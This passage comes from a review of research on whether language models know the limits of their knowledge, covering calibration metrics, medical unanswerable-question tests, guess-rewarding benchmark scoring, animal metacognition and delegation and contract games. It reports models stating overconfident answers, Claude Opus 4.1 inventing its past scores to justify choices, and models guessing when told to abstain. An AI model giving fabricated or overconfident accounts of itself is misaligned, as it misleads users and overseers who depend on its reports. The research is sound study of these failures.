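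Liu and colleagues cite M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 from another study of stated confidence, which included GPT-5.2. A typical person scores about 0.8 on simple two-choice tasks, so these models are in the human range. But the models and people did different tasks, and even a single model's M-ratio varies from task to task.

Servajean and Servajean also tested a form of control by telling the models that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong, without telling them to avoid it. All three models shifted their criterion in the appropriate direction, giving the risky answer less readily.

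M-ratios for open-ended questions are much less trustworthy. Cacioli withdrew his own from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) when he revised the paper in July. An open question has no pair of options from which to calculate d′. If a researcher uses "right" and "wrong" as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model does. Some of the values in the range that Liu and colleagues cite may have the same problem, since that study wasn't limited to two-choice questions.

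Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

share = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness),

where I is the information that confidence carries about correctness and H is the uncertainty beforehand. It is 0 if confidence is useless. Among four small models from 2023 and 2024, the share on 5,000 trivia questions ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the lowest share.

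Even these results depended on the marking. Cacioli's first automatic marker often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and for one model it missed 53% of the answers that people accepted. After he corrected the marker, Mistral fell from first place to third.

### Three ways to get a confidence value

Studies disagree about whether models know the limits of their knowledge. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes some of this disagreement to differences in how researchers obtain a confidence value. Researchers commonly use three methods.

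The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, as Cash and colleagues did. A second way is to use the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of one) as it writes its answer one token at a time. For an answer of several tokens, Cacioli averages the logarithms of their probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is equivalent to √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6 per token. The third way is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording of the answers, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten name the same city, the confidence is 70%.

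These values differ because they measure different things. Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce a particular wording. Even if a model gives almost all its probability to Lisbon as the answer, that probability may be split between "Lisbon" and "The city is Lisbon". Counting how often answers agree avoids this problem, as long as answers with the same meaning are counted together. But a model that has firmly learned a mistake will repeat it every time and score perfectly on agreement.

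A model's stated confidence is text like the rest of its output, and the model may produce it largely by imitating how people write about confidence. Like people, models often give round numbers. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of the confidence values that models gave on a scale of 0 to 100 were one of three round numbers. Liu and colleagues report that a scale of 0 to 20 gave consistently better results, although the models' knowledge had not changed.

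Stated confidence can also change with the role a model is playing. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 answered questions as an expert, as a layman, or as people of different ages, races and genders. Their confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. Their confidence also varied less with question difficulty than people's does.

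On exam questions, models' stated confidence has often been nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, GPT-4o answered 237 questions from a Chinese nursing exam. It rated its confidence at 8 or higher on 165 of the 166 questions it got right and on 67 of the 71 it got wrong.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 American medical exam questions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, consistently stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high overall, but they were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. Nearly all of the probability tended to be on one option when a model was right, but it was often spread over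 several when the model was wrong. These models are older, but the result illustrates why a test that relies on stated confidence can miss information that a model has.

### How training on human preferences affects confidence

Token probabilities can be well calibrated to begin with because of how language models first learn. They predict text, and the penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that answer A follows a question 70% of the time and answer B follows the rest of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average penalty is

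−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.7. The model does best by giving each answer the probability it deserves.

Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Suppose, to simplify, that A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3. The average score is now

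0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. The model does best by always answering A. Its token probability for A will then be 100%, and so will the agreement between repeated answers, even if A is right only 70% of the time. In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, so the distortion is smaller.

Preference training may also raise models' stated confidence if people tend to choose answers that sound sure. Liu and colleagues list this kind of training among the causes of overconfidence, along with training data with few examples of failure or doubt.

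But calibration can worsen without any loss of sensitivity, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. Cacioli's data allow a rough check, because he tested the small Llama 3 model before and after the training that made it an assistant, which included preference training. Its AUROC on trivia questions fell from 0.847 to 0.833. The share of uncertainty that its confidence removed fell from 0.30 to 0.26 on those questions but rose from 0.145 to 0.157 on a second set. So there was little sign of consistent harm to sensitivity in this one model.

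Liu and colleagues report Cacioli's suggestion that preference training particularly harms self-assessment in science, but he based it on the M-ratios he has since withdrawn. In the revised results, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. One of them hadn't had preference training, so the training can't be the whole explanation.

### Longer reasoning, weaker self-assessment

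Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which raises their accuracy on hard problems. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this reasoning made models worse at noticing their mistakes, in five experiments with 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better, but they weren't reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some series, the smallest model was better at this than larger ones.

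Sha and colleagues attribute this to the models' long, deterministic chains of reasoning, which improved the answers but made them harder for the models to evaluate. A likely reason is that once a model has written several hundred words in favour of an answer, the answer follows from that text even if it contains an early mistake, so right and wrong answers look equally well supported. When Sha and colleagues trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models also became worse at judging their answers.

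The effect is more convincing because greater accuracy usually raises measures such as AUROC. However, Liu and colleagues point out that all the experiments had the models manipulate digits. A slip in such a task can be very hard to spot afterwards, and it isn't clear that the same would happen with a legal question, for example.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found in *Thinking Out Loud* that training on chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can each improve the calibration of stated confidence. This finding and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If a model always states 95% confidence, training that raises its accuracy from 60% to 93% greatly improves its calibration but not its sensitivity.

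### Stated and internal uncertainty

A model's wording should express the uncertainty that shows in its token probabilities or repeated answers. Liu and colleagues call this faithful calibration, whereas ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and says it is certain is faithful but badly calibrated. It would be unfaithful if it split its attempts evenly between two answers and still called each one certain.

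Liu and colleagues report that leading models, both open and proprietary, largely fail at this. Specialised prompts and existing methods for improving calibration didn't solve the problem. Telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition did help, as did rewarding it during training for assessing its own answers accurately. The effect of the instruction suggests that the models already had some of the information but weren't expressing it.

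Cash and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which users' confidence in a model's answers was higher than the confidence indicated by the model's token probabilities. Most users never see those probabilities, so they can judge the model's confidence only by how fluent and assured its answer sounds.

Some newer models may be better at reporting what goes on inside them. According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether models could say how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but GPT-4o, which was used for many of the results above, did not.

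## Medical questions that have no right answer

Every question in the confidence tests had a right answer, but people also ask chatbots questions that nobody could answer. A patient may leave out an important test result or ask about a condition that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues say that a clinical system may need to reply "I don't know" when evidence conflicts, when key patient information is missing, or when the question is outside its scope, so that a clinician can review the case.

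In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues test this with a set of questions called MetaMedQA. They took multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, changed some so that no medical answer was right, and added others that can't be answered at all.

### How the test works

MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions with six options each: four medical answers, "None of the above", and "I don't know or cannot answer". According to *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), the right answer is one of the medical answers for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. Of those 162, 100 concern a fictional organ. The rest are malformed, which *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) defines as lacking critical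 information. Some refer to pictures or other media that aren't there.

The examples in this table are invented, but they work in the same way.

| Type | Invented example | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| No correct option | A sailor has eaten only biscuits and dried meat for months, and his gums are bleeding. Which vitamin does he lack: A, B12, D or K? | None of the above (he lacks vitamin C) |
| Malformed | What does this patient's heart tracing show? (There is no tracing.) | I don't know or cannot answer |
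| Fictional organ | Which hormone does the velorin gland release during sleep? | I don't know or cannot answer |

The test has two special scores. Missing-answer recall is the share of the 115 questions on which the model chooses "None of the above". Unknown recall is the share of the 162 questions on which it chooses "I don't know or cannot answer".

### What models scored

In the original study, GPT-4o scored 3.7% on "unknown recall", or about 6 of 162 questions. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and to Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text.

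| Model | All questions | Questions with a right medical answer | Missing-answer recall | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | – | 46.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 82.7% | 94.6% | 73.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 80.7% | 93.2% | 69.6% | 4.3% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 86.5% | 53.9% | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Sol got far more questions right than GPT-4o but was hardly any better at choosing "I don't know". With reasoning, it made 237 errors on the whole test, and 148 of them were on the 162 unanswerable questions. These results are preliminary because each model took the test only once and the prompts differed from those used with GPT-4o.

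The marking is also strict. It counts "None of the above" as wrong, although that is a defensible answer to a question about the hormones of an organ that doesn't exist. Even if that answer counted as right, GPT-6 Sol would have got many of the 100 questions about the fictional organ wrong, since it chose one of the medical answers 63 times with reasoning and 40 times without. Reasoning made the model slightly better at medicine but seems to have made it more likely to answer as if the organ were real, though a single run is weak evidence for that.

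The order of the options could matter too, since "I don't know or cannot answer" always came last. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a collection of medical benchmarks and found that answer order affected their choices, especially those of smaller models and Grok 4.

### Not knowing, knowing it and saying so

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are sitting an anatomy exam and none of them can remember the bones of the wrist. Ana writes down the bones of the ankle, convinced that she is right. Ben knows he is stuck but writes something anyway, because a blank earns nothing. Carla leaves the answer blank. Ben and Carla both know that they don't know the answer, but only Carla shows it. An examiner couldn't tell from the written answers that Ben, unlike Ana, knew he was guessing.

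Unknown recall counts only people like Carla. Asking people how sure they are helps to tell an Ana from a Ben. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had GPT-6 Sol state a probability for every option, and it gave at least 90% to the option it chose in 180 of its 237 errors. Only 89 of its errors were on questions that had an answer, so at least 91 of those 180 were on unanswerable ones, and in those cases GPT-6 Sol resembles Ana.

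Across the whole test, Jev gave a probability that high to only 48 wrong answers. It got 145 of the unanswerable questions wrong, so it must have given a lower probability to its answer on at least 97 of them. That is closer to Ben, but nobody has checked whether Jev gives low probabilities more often on unanswerable questions than on difficult ordinary ones.

MetaMedQA is also an imperfect test of self-knowledge, because its unanswerable questions are unanswerable for everyone. Recognising one takes a first-order judgement about the question, such as "there is no such gland". Choosing "None of the above" requires knowing enough medicine to rule out four answers, so GPT-6 Sol's 73.9% may reflect its medical knowledge more than any self-monitoring. Questions that an expert could answer but the model can't are a better test of whether a model knows its limits.

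### Are the models just following instructions?

Exam takers are told to pick the right option, and GPT-6 Sol's prompt was "Which option is the correct answer to this question?" A model that picks a medical answer may therefore be following instructions, much as a prompt that implies there is a picture encourages models to describe one. A student who had never heard of the velorin gland might also guess, assuming that the examiner had heard of it.

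Good evidence suggests that the exam setting matters. When Griot and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, its unknown recall rose from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%, depending on the prompt. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) asked models to state with each answer whether they needed more information. GPT-5.5's unknown recall was 56.2%. Even the small GPT-4.1 nano, which got only 56.4% of all the questions right, reached 25.9%, about three times GPT-6 Sol's score. The extra question is the most likely reason, since it's hard to see why a much weaker model would otherwise do so much better.

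Signal detection theory helps show what a warning might change. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol rejected all four medical answers, by choosing either of the other two options, on 44 of the 162 unanswerable questions and on 25 of the 1,096 ordinary ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 1.3. So the model can tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent, but it has a strong bias towards giving a medical answer. A warning could reduce this bias without making the model better at telling the questions apart. To find out, researchers would also have to report how often a warned model rejects ordinary questions.

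But obedience can't be the whole explanation. "I don't know or cannot answer" was one of the listed options, so choosing it would also have followed the instruction. GPT-6 Sol could have obeyed and still given its choice a low probability, but in most of these cases it didn't. GPT-4o missed about half of the unanswerable questions even when it was warned, and my patient with the missing test result wouldn't have warned it.

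### Would doctors do better?

The MetaMedQA scores above all come from models, so they don't show how often doctors would mistake a fictional organ for a real one. The closest comparison with people comes from PubMedQA, a set of research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the summary of a medical study. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol got 78.2% right, almost the same as the 78.0% reported for a single human annotator. But when the right answer was "maybe" because the evidence was inconclusive, GPT-6 Sol gave that answer only 25.5% of the time. It scored about 0.65 on a measure that weights the three answers equally, while the annotator scored 0.72, so the annotator was probably better at recognising inconclusive evidence.

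Models can outperform people when a medical question has a right answer. GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis in 82% of 33 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while an average of 31% of votes in the journal's reader polls went to the right diagnosis. The readers chose to take part, and their expertise is unknown.

Merenda and colleagues describe a benchmark, MedARC-QA, that tests for the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. Models did worse than physicians on it and were often overconfident. A model that explains a fictional organ may be making a similar mistake by treating the question as an ordinary exam question.

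### Why scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that models guess because their training and testing reward guessing.

Their account begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. A person's name doesn't indicate her birthday, for example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if everything it read was true.

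Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions with four options. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

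The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main cause. Whether it is depends on how much developers train their models to do well on such benchmarks, which they rarely disclose. Scoring also doesn't explain why a model would report 90% confidence in a fact about a fictional organ, since a model can guess to earn points and still report that it is guessing.

### When an answer is worth the risk

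Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering pays only if this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

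p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) > 0.

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) Someone who is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70%, she can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. With t = 0, as in most benchmarks, a wrong answer loses nothing, so she should always guess.

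The table shows how the penalty affects the scores of GPT-6 Sol and Jev on DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 hard diagnostic cases. Scores are in points per 100 cases, calculated from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's reported figures.

| Model and policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol answers everything | 82 | 18 | 82 | 30 |
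| GPT-6 Sol answers only if at least 90% sure | 65 | 6 | 65 | 46 |
| Jev answers everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | −61 |
| Jev answers only if at least 90% sure | 13 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

Caution lowers GPT-6 Sol's score by 17 points without a penalty but raises it by 16 with one. Jev gains even more from caution but still ends up barely above zero, because the rule relies on the model's confidence values, and only 76% of the answers to which Jev gave at least 90% confidence were right.

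Models may also fail to follow an instruction to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty of this kind. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer that an expert could know, so a model that can't answer lacks knowledge that it could have had. The prompt tells the model to make clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model that followed this instruction would abstain when it didn't know, so obedience can't explain its guessing.

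Another model marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. Because the rate excludes fully correct answers, a model with a rate of 80% may still be right quite often.

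At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. One model declined 58% of the questions, and no other declined more than 35%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently hallucinate less.

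These models all have successors, and the questions were selected to be hard for the models of the time, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But they show how much a ranking depends on the penalty. The next table gives each model's estimated score per 100 questions under three penalties, based on the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
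|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 16 | −6 | −50 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as the other models. It ranks last when wrong answers carry no penalty and first when they lose 3 points, because it declined so many of the questions it couldn't answer. The prompt didn't mention any penalty, and the models might have declined more questions if it had stated the 3-point one. Without a stated penalty, a model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows the prompt as well as one that answers when it is 51% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state a confidence threshold. A model with good self-knowledge could then adjust to any threshold, and testers could check whether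 it does.

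## Choices that reveal self-knowledge: delegation games and costly tasks

When wrong answers carry a penalty, people's decisions about whether to answer can show how well they know their own limits, even if nobody asks them. Psychologists who study animals have used this idea since the 1990s, because a monkey can't say "I don't remember". *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* explains that an experimenter can let the animal choose between a memory test with a large reward for a correct response and a small, certain reward for skipping the test. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should skip the tests it would fail.

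Unlike animals, language models can say "I don't remember", but they may just be imitating how people write, as with their stated confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed the animal researchers' approach and had models play games that reward self-knowledge.

### Monkeys that can skip a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed macaques a picture and later tested whether they could pick it out from others. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test and get a less tasty food instead. On the rest, it had to take the test. If the monkey declined at random, it would be right equally often on tests it chose and tests it had to take.

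According to a summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys remembered less after longer delays and declined more of those tests, but they still did well after long delays when they could choose whether to take the test. A monkey that had only learned to decline after a long delay would do no better on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take after the same delay.

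Hampton's later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), distinguishes private signals, such as finding that a memory comes to mind, from public cues that an onlooker could use equally well. The first animal studied in this way, a dolphin, had to indicate whether a tone was exactly 2,100 hertz or lower, and could press a third paddle to avoid the question. It mostly did so for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest. But it could have learned to avoid those tones without feeling unsure.

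Hampton also describes a problem with showing the test and the option to decline at the same time. An animal that doesn't know the answer hesitates, which gives it more time to press the decline button. Making the animal choose before it sees the test prevents this. To rule out learned cues, researchers can change the conditions and check whether the animal still declines the right tests. Templer and Hampton (2011) ran several tests of this kind in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline when the experimenter hasn't shown them a picture to remember. The evidence has held up well since. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during the test.

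### Does declining require a thought about one's own mind?

Peter Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), accepts that these monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions, but he doubts that they think about their own minds to do so. A person who says she took the test whenever she could recall the picture could have followed a simpler rule, "Take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture comes to mind. Because that rule is about the screen, she can decline the test when no picture comes to mind without having to think that her memory is poor.

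Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, make a similar argument about tests in which animals compare lines or patterns. They think the animal imagines each response, expects answering a hard trial to end badly, and picks the safer option. This is a judgement of risk, which needn't be about the animal's own uncertainty. The behaviour of capuchin monkeys fits this account. The monkeys made poor use of the option to decline when there were two possible answers and a guess was right half the time, but they began to decline sensibly when the experimenters raised the number of answers to six, which made guessing much riskier.

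The most direct evidence comes from people. Carruthers and Williams describe a study they conducted with Nicholson and others. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task like those given to monkeys, with an option to decline, and also rated their confidence in similar judgements. Performance on one task was almost unrelated to performance on the other. The autistic adults declined as sensibly as the non-autistic adults but rated their confidence less accurately.

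Unreliable scores would also produce a correlation near zero, and Rahnev found that individual metacognition scores are often very unreliable. Noise is less likely to explain the difference between the groups. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that people could have two separate kinds of metacognition, one for acting and one for reporting.

If Carruthers is right, the monkeys' choices still show awareness in the functional sense, because information about what they remember guides what they do. But the choices don't show that a monkey represents itself as remembering, and a language model's choices don't show this kind of self-representation either.

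### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 3 and several versions of Gemini. Each model first took a baseline test on its own. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones. Ackerman used multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both. The models got 30–75% right on the multiple-choice versions and 9–42% on the short-answer ones.

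In the game, the prompt shows the model a record of 50 questions, including which ones its teammate got right. The teammate is fictional, so Ackerman can set its accuracy. The model then receives other questions from the baseline test one at a time, and can answer each one itself or delegate it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible.

A model could do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone, just as the dolphin could by avoiding certain tones. Ackerman therefore measured how closely a model's decisions matched its own baseline results after statistically removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and how much of it consisted of numbers and symbols. Where he had a model's token probabilities, he also asked the model what share of college-educated people would know each answer and checked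 whether that estimate explained its decisions.

The measure is a partial correlation that controls for visible difficulty. It is 0 if the decisions are otherwise unrelated to what the model got right, and 1 if they match it perfectly.

### A round with numbers

Suppose a model would get 50 out of 100 questions right, and its teammate would get 60% right whichever questions the model delegates. The model should answer a question only if its own chance of being right is above 60%. Delegating raises the team's chance of being right by 15 percentage points if the model's own chance is 45%, but lowers it by 20 points if the model's chance is 80%.

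Delegating all 100 questions would earn the team 60 points. The table shows what happens if the model answers 50 and delegates 50, depending on how closely its choices match what it knows. For simplicity, it assumes that visible difficulty has no effect.

| Correlation between answering and being right | Right among the 50 it answers | Right among the 50 it delegates | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
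| 0 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

At 0.2, the model's choices do reflect some self-knowledge, but the team would score just as well if the model delegated everything.

### How well the models delegated

Many of the models delegated better than chance after the correction for visible difficulty, and newer models generally did better than older ones. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets.

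These figures may underestimate how much models use their confidence, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of each baseline answer, which measures how widely the model's probability was spread over the options. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model can't use its final token probabilities while it is still computing them, but Ackerman thinks a related signal earlier in the network may influence the decision.

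Other factors influenced the decisions too. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were almost always too ready to answer, which Ackerman suspects is a habit from their training on human preferences. Models also misjudged the questions' difficulty. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better results. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numeric answers, although they did better than average on them.

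Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than either player would alone, which is what the game is meant to reward. It beat the better player by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored well below its better player.

When the prompt left room for an explanation, Claude Opus 4.1 often gave one, and these explanations are a good reason to prefer choices to self-report as evidence. It sometimes made up its score on the 50 earlier questions. In one response it said it had got 22% right and so would delegate, and in another it said it had got 64% right and so would answer. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it probably made up its reasons.

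Ackerman also compared the game with asking models for their confidence. Stated confidence generally depended more on how hard a question looked, and less on entropy, than decisions in the game did. In a simpler game with no teammate, where models could pass on a question or answer and risk losing a point, their choices again depended more on how hard the question looked.

One of Ackerman's controls addresses a problem that Hampton raised about hesitating animals. An uncertain model that can answer or delegate in the same step may delegate just because no single answer is strong enough to compete with that option. Ackerman therefore had several models decide first whether to delegate and answer later. The effect became smaller but generally remained, so competition between responses probably accounts for only part of it.

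### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can work out its own earlier answer. Knowing what you would say is different from knowing that you can answer a question. For example, people with a word on the tip of their tongue are often right that they know it, even though they can't produce it.

The model sees a question from the baseline test again. The prompt tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing what the answer was, and asks for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models also change some answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

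(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its score is 40/80, or 0.5, which is roughly the highest any model achieved.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking options it considers implausible, or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models for which he had probabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than in the neutral version on both multiple-choice sets, and none of the three strategies explained their results. When they switched, they tended to choose what had been their second choice at baseline.

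Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they work out their earlier answers, because an answer should be easiest to work out when the model was sure of it. Perhaps a confident model doesn't accept that it was wrong. Sometimes it would be right not to, because Ackerman gave the same message about answers that had been correct. If so, the score also reflects how readily a model accepts criticism, and a low score needn't mean that it can't predict its own answer.

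### Predicting success before trying

Ackerman tested models' decisions about short exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examines whether models can predict which programming tasks they will complete successfully. Such predictions matter more when a task takes hours or a failed attempt does damage.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one. The prompt warned that failing a task they had said they could solve would be a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. Models that can reason before answering were not allowed to, because they might otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

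Barkan and colleagues define overconfidence as the average predicted chance of success minus the share of tasks solved. A model that predicts 80% on average and solves 50% is overconfident by 30 percentage points. They measured sensitivity, which they call discriminatory power, with AUROC. Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance. The AUROCs were similar to those Cash and colleagues found for models on questions such as trivia.

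### Contracts that can lose money

In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts for Python tasks. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, which matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty at a threshold of 50%. If p is the chance of success, accepting earns $(2p − 1) on average, so to maximize its expected earnings, a model should accept only if p is above 50%.

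Suppose the model's real chance of success is 40% but it estimates 75%. It accepts the contract because its estimate implies an expected profit of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = $0.50. The real expected profit is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −$0.20. Over 100 such contracts, the model would lose about $20 instead of earning the $50 its estimate implies. A model with an accurate estimate would decline them all and lose nothing.

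Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that each model could fulfil half of them. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that always knew which tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers kept the record of earlier contracts in the prompt and told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

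Even so, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts, about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but all the models remained overconfident.

Sonnet 3.5 improved without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Signal detection theory shows how this is possible. Suppose a model accepts 98% of the contracts it can fulfil and 85% of those it can't. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, is 1, and it earns about 6 cents per contract offered. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 69% of the contracts it can fulfil and 31% of those it can't, its d′ is still 1, but it earns 19 cents. Sonnet 3.5 seems to have learned from failure to be more cautious in general,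 but to have learned little about its particular weaknesses.

The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated estimates. All the models were averse to risk and turned down some contracts that would have been profitable by their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high.

This consistency suggests that the estimates reflect what drives a model's choices, but the order of the answers weakens that evidence. The prompt required the model to write the percentage immediately before the decision, so the model may have based its decision on the number it had just written. Asking some models only for a decision would test this.

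The experiment also wasn't designed to isolate self-knowledge. Most of the models were given only tasks that every model in the original group had solved or that every one had failed. A general sense of which programming tasks are hard for language models, which is a public cue in Hampton's terms, would have been enough to tell the two kinds of task apart. Ackerman tried to remove such cues, but Barkan and colleagues didn't need to, because the source of a good estimate didn't matter for their purpose.

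### Confidence during long tasks

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair. Each model could run up to 70 commands per problem. It estimated its chance of success after each command and again after submitting its repair. The instructions made accurate estimates the top priority, above solving the problem.

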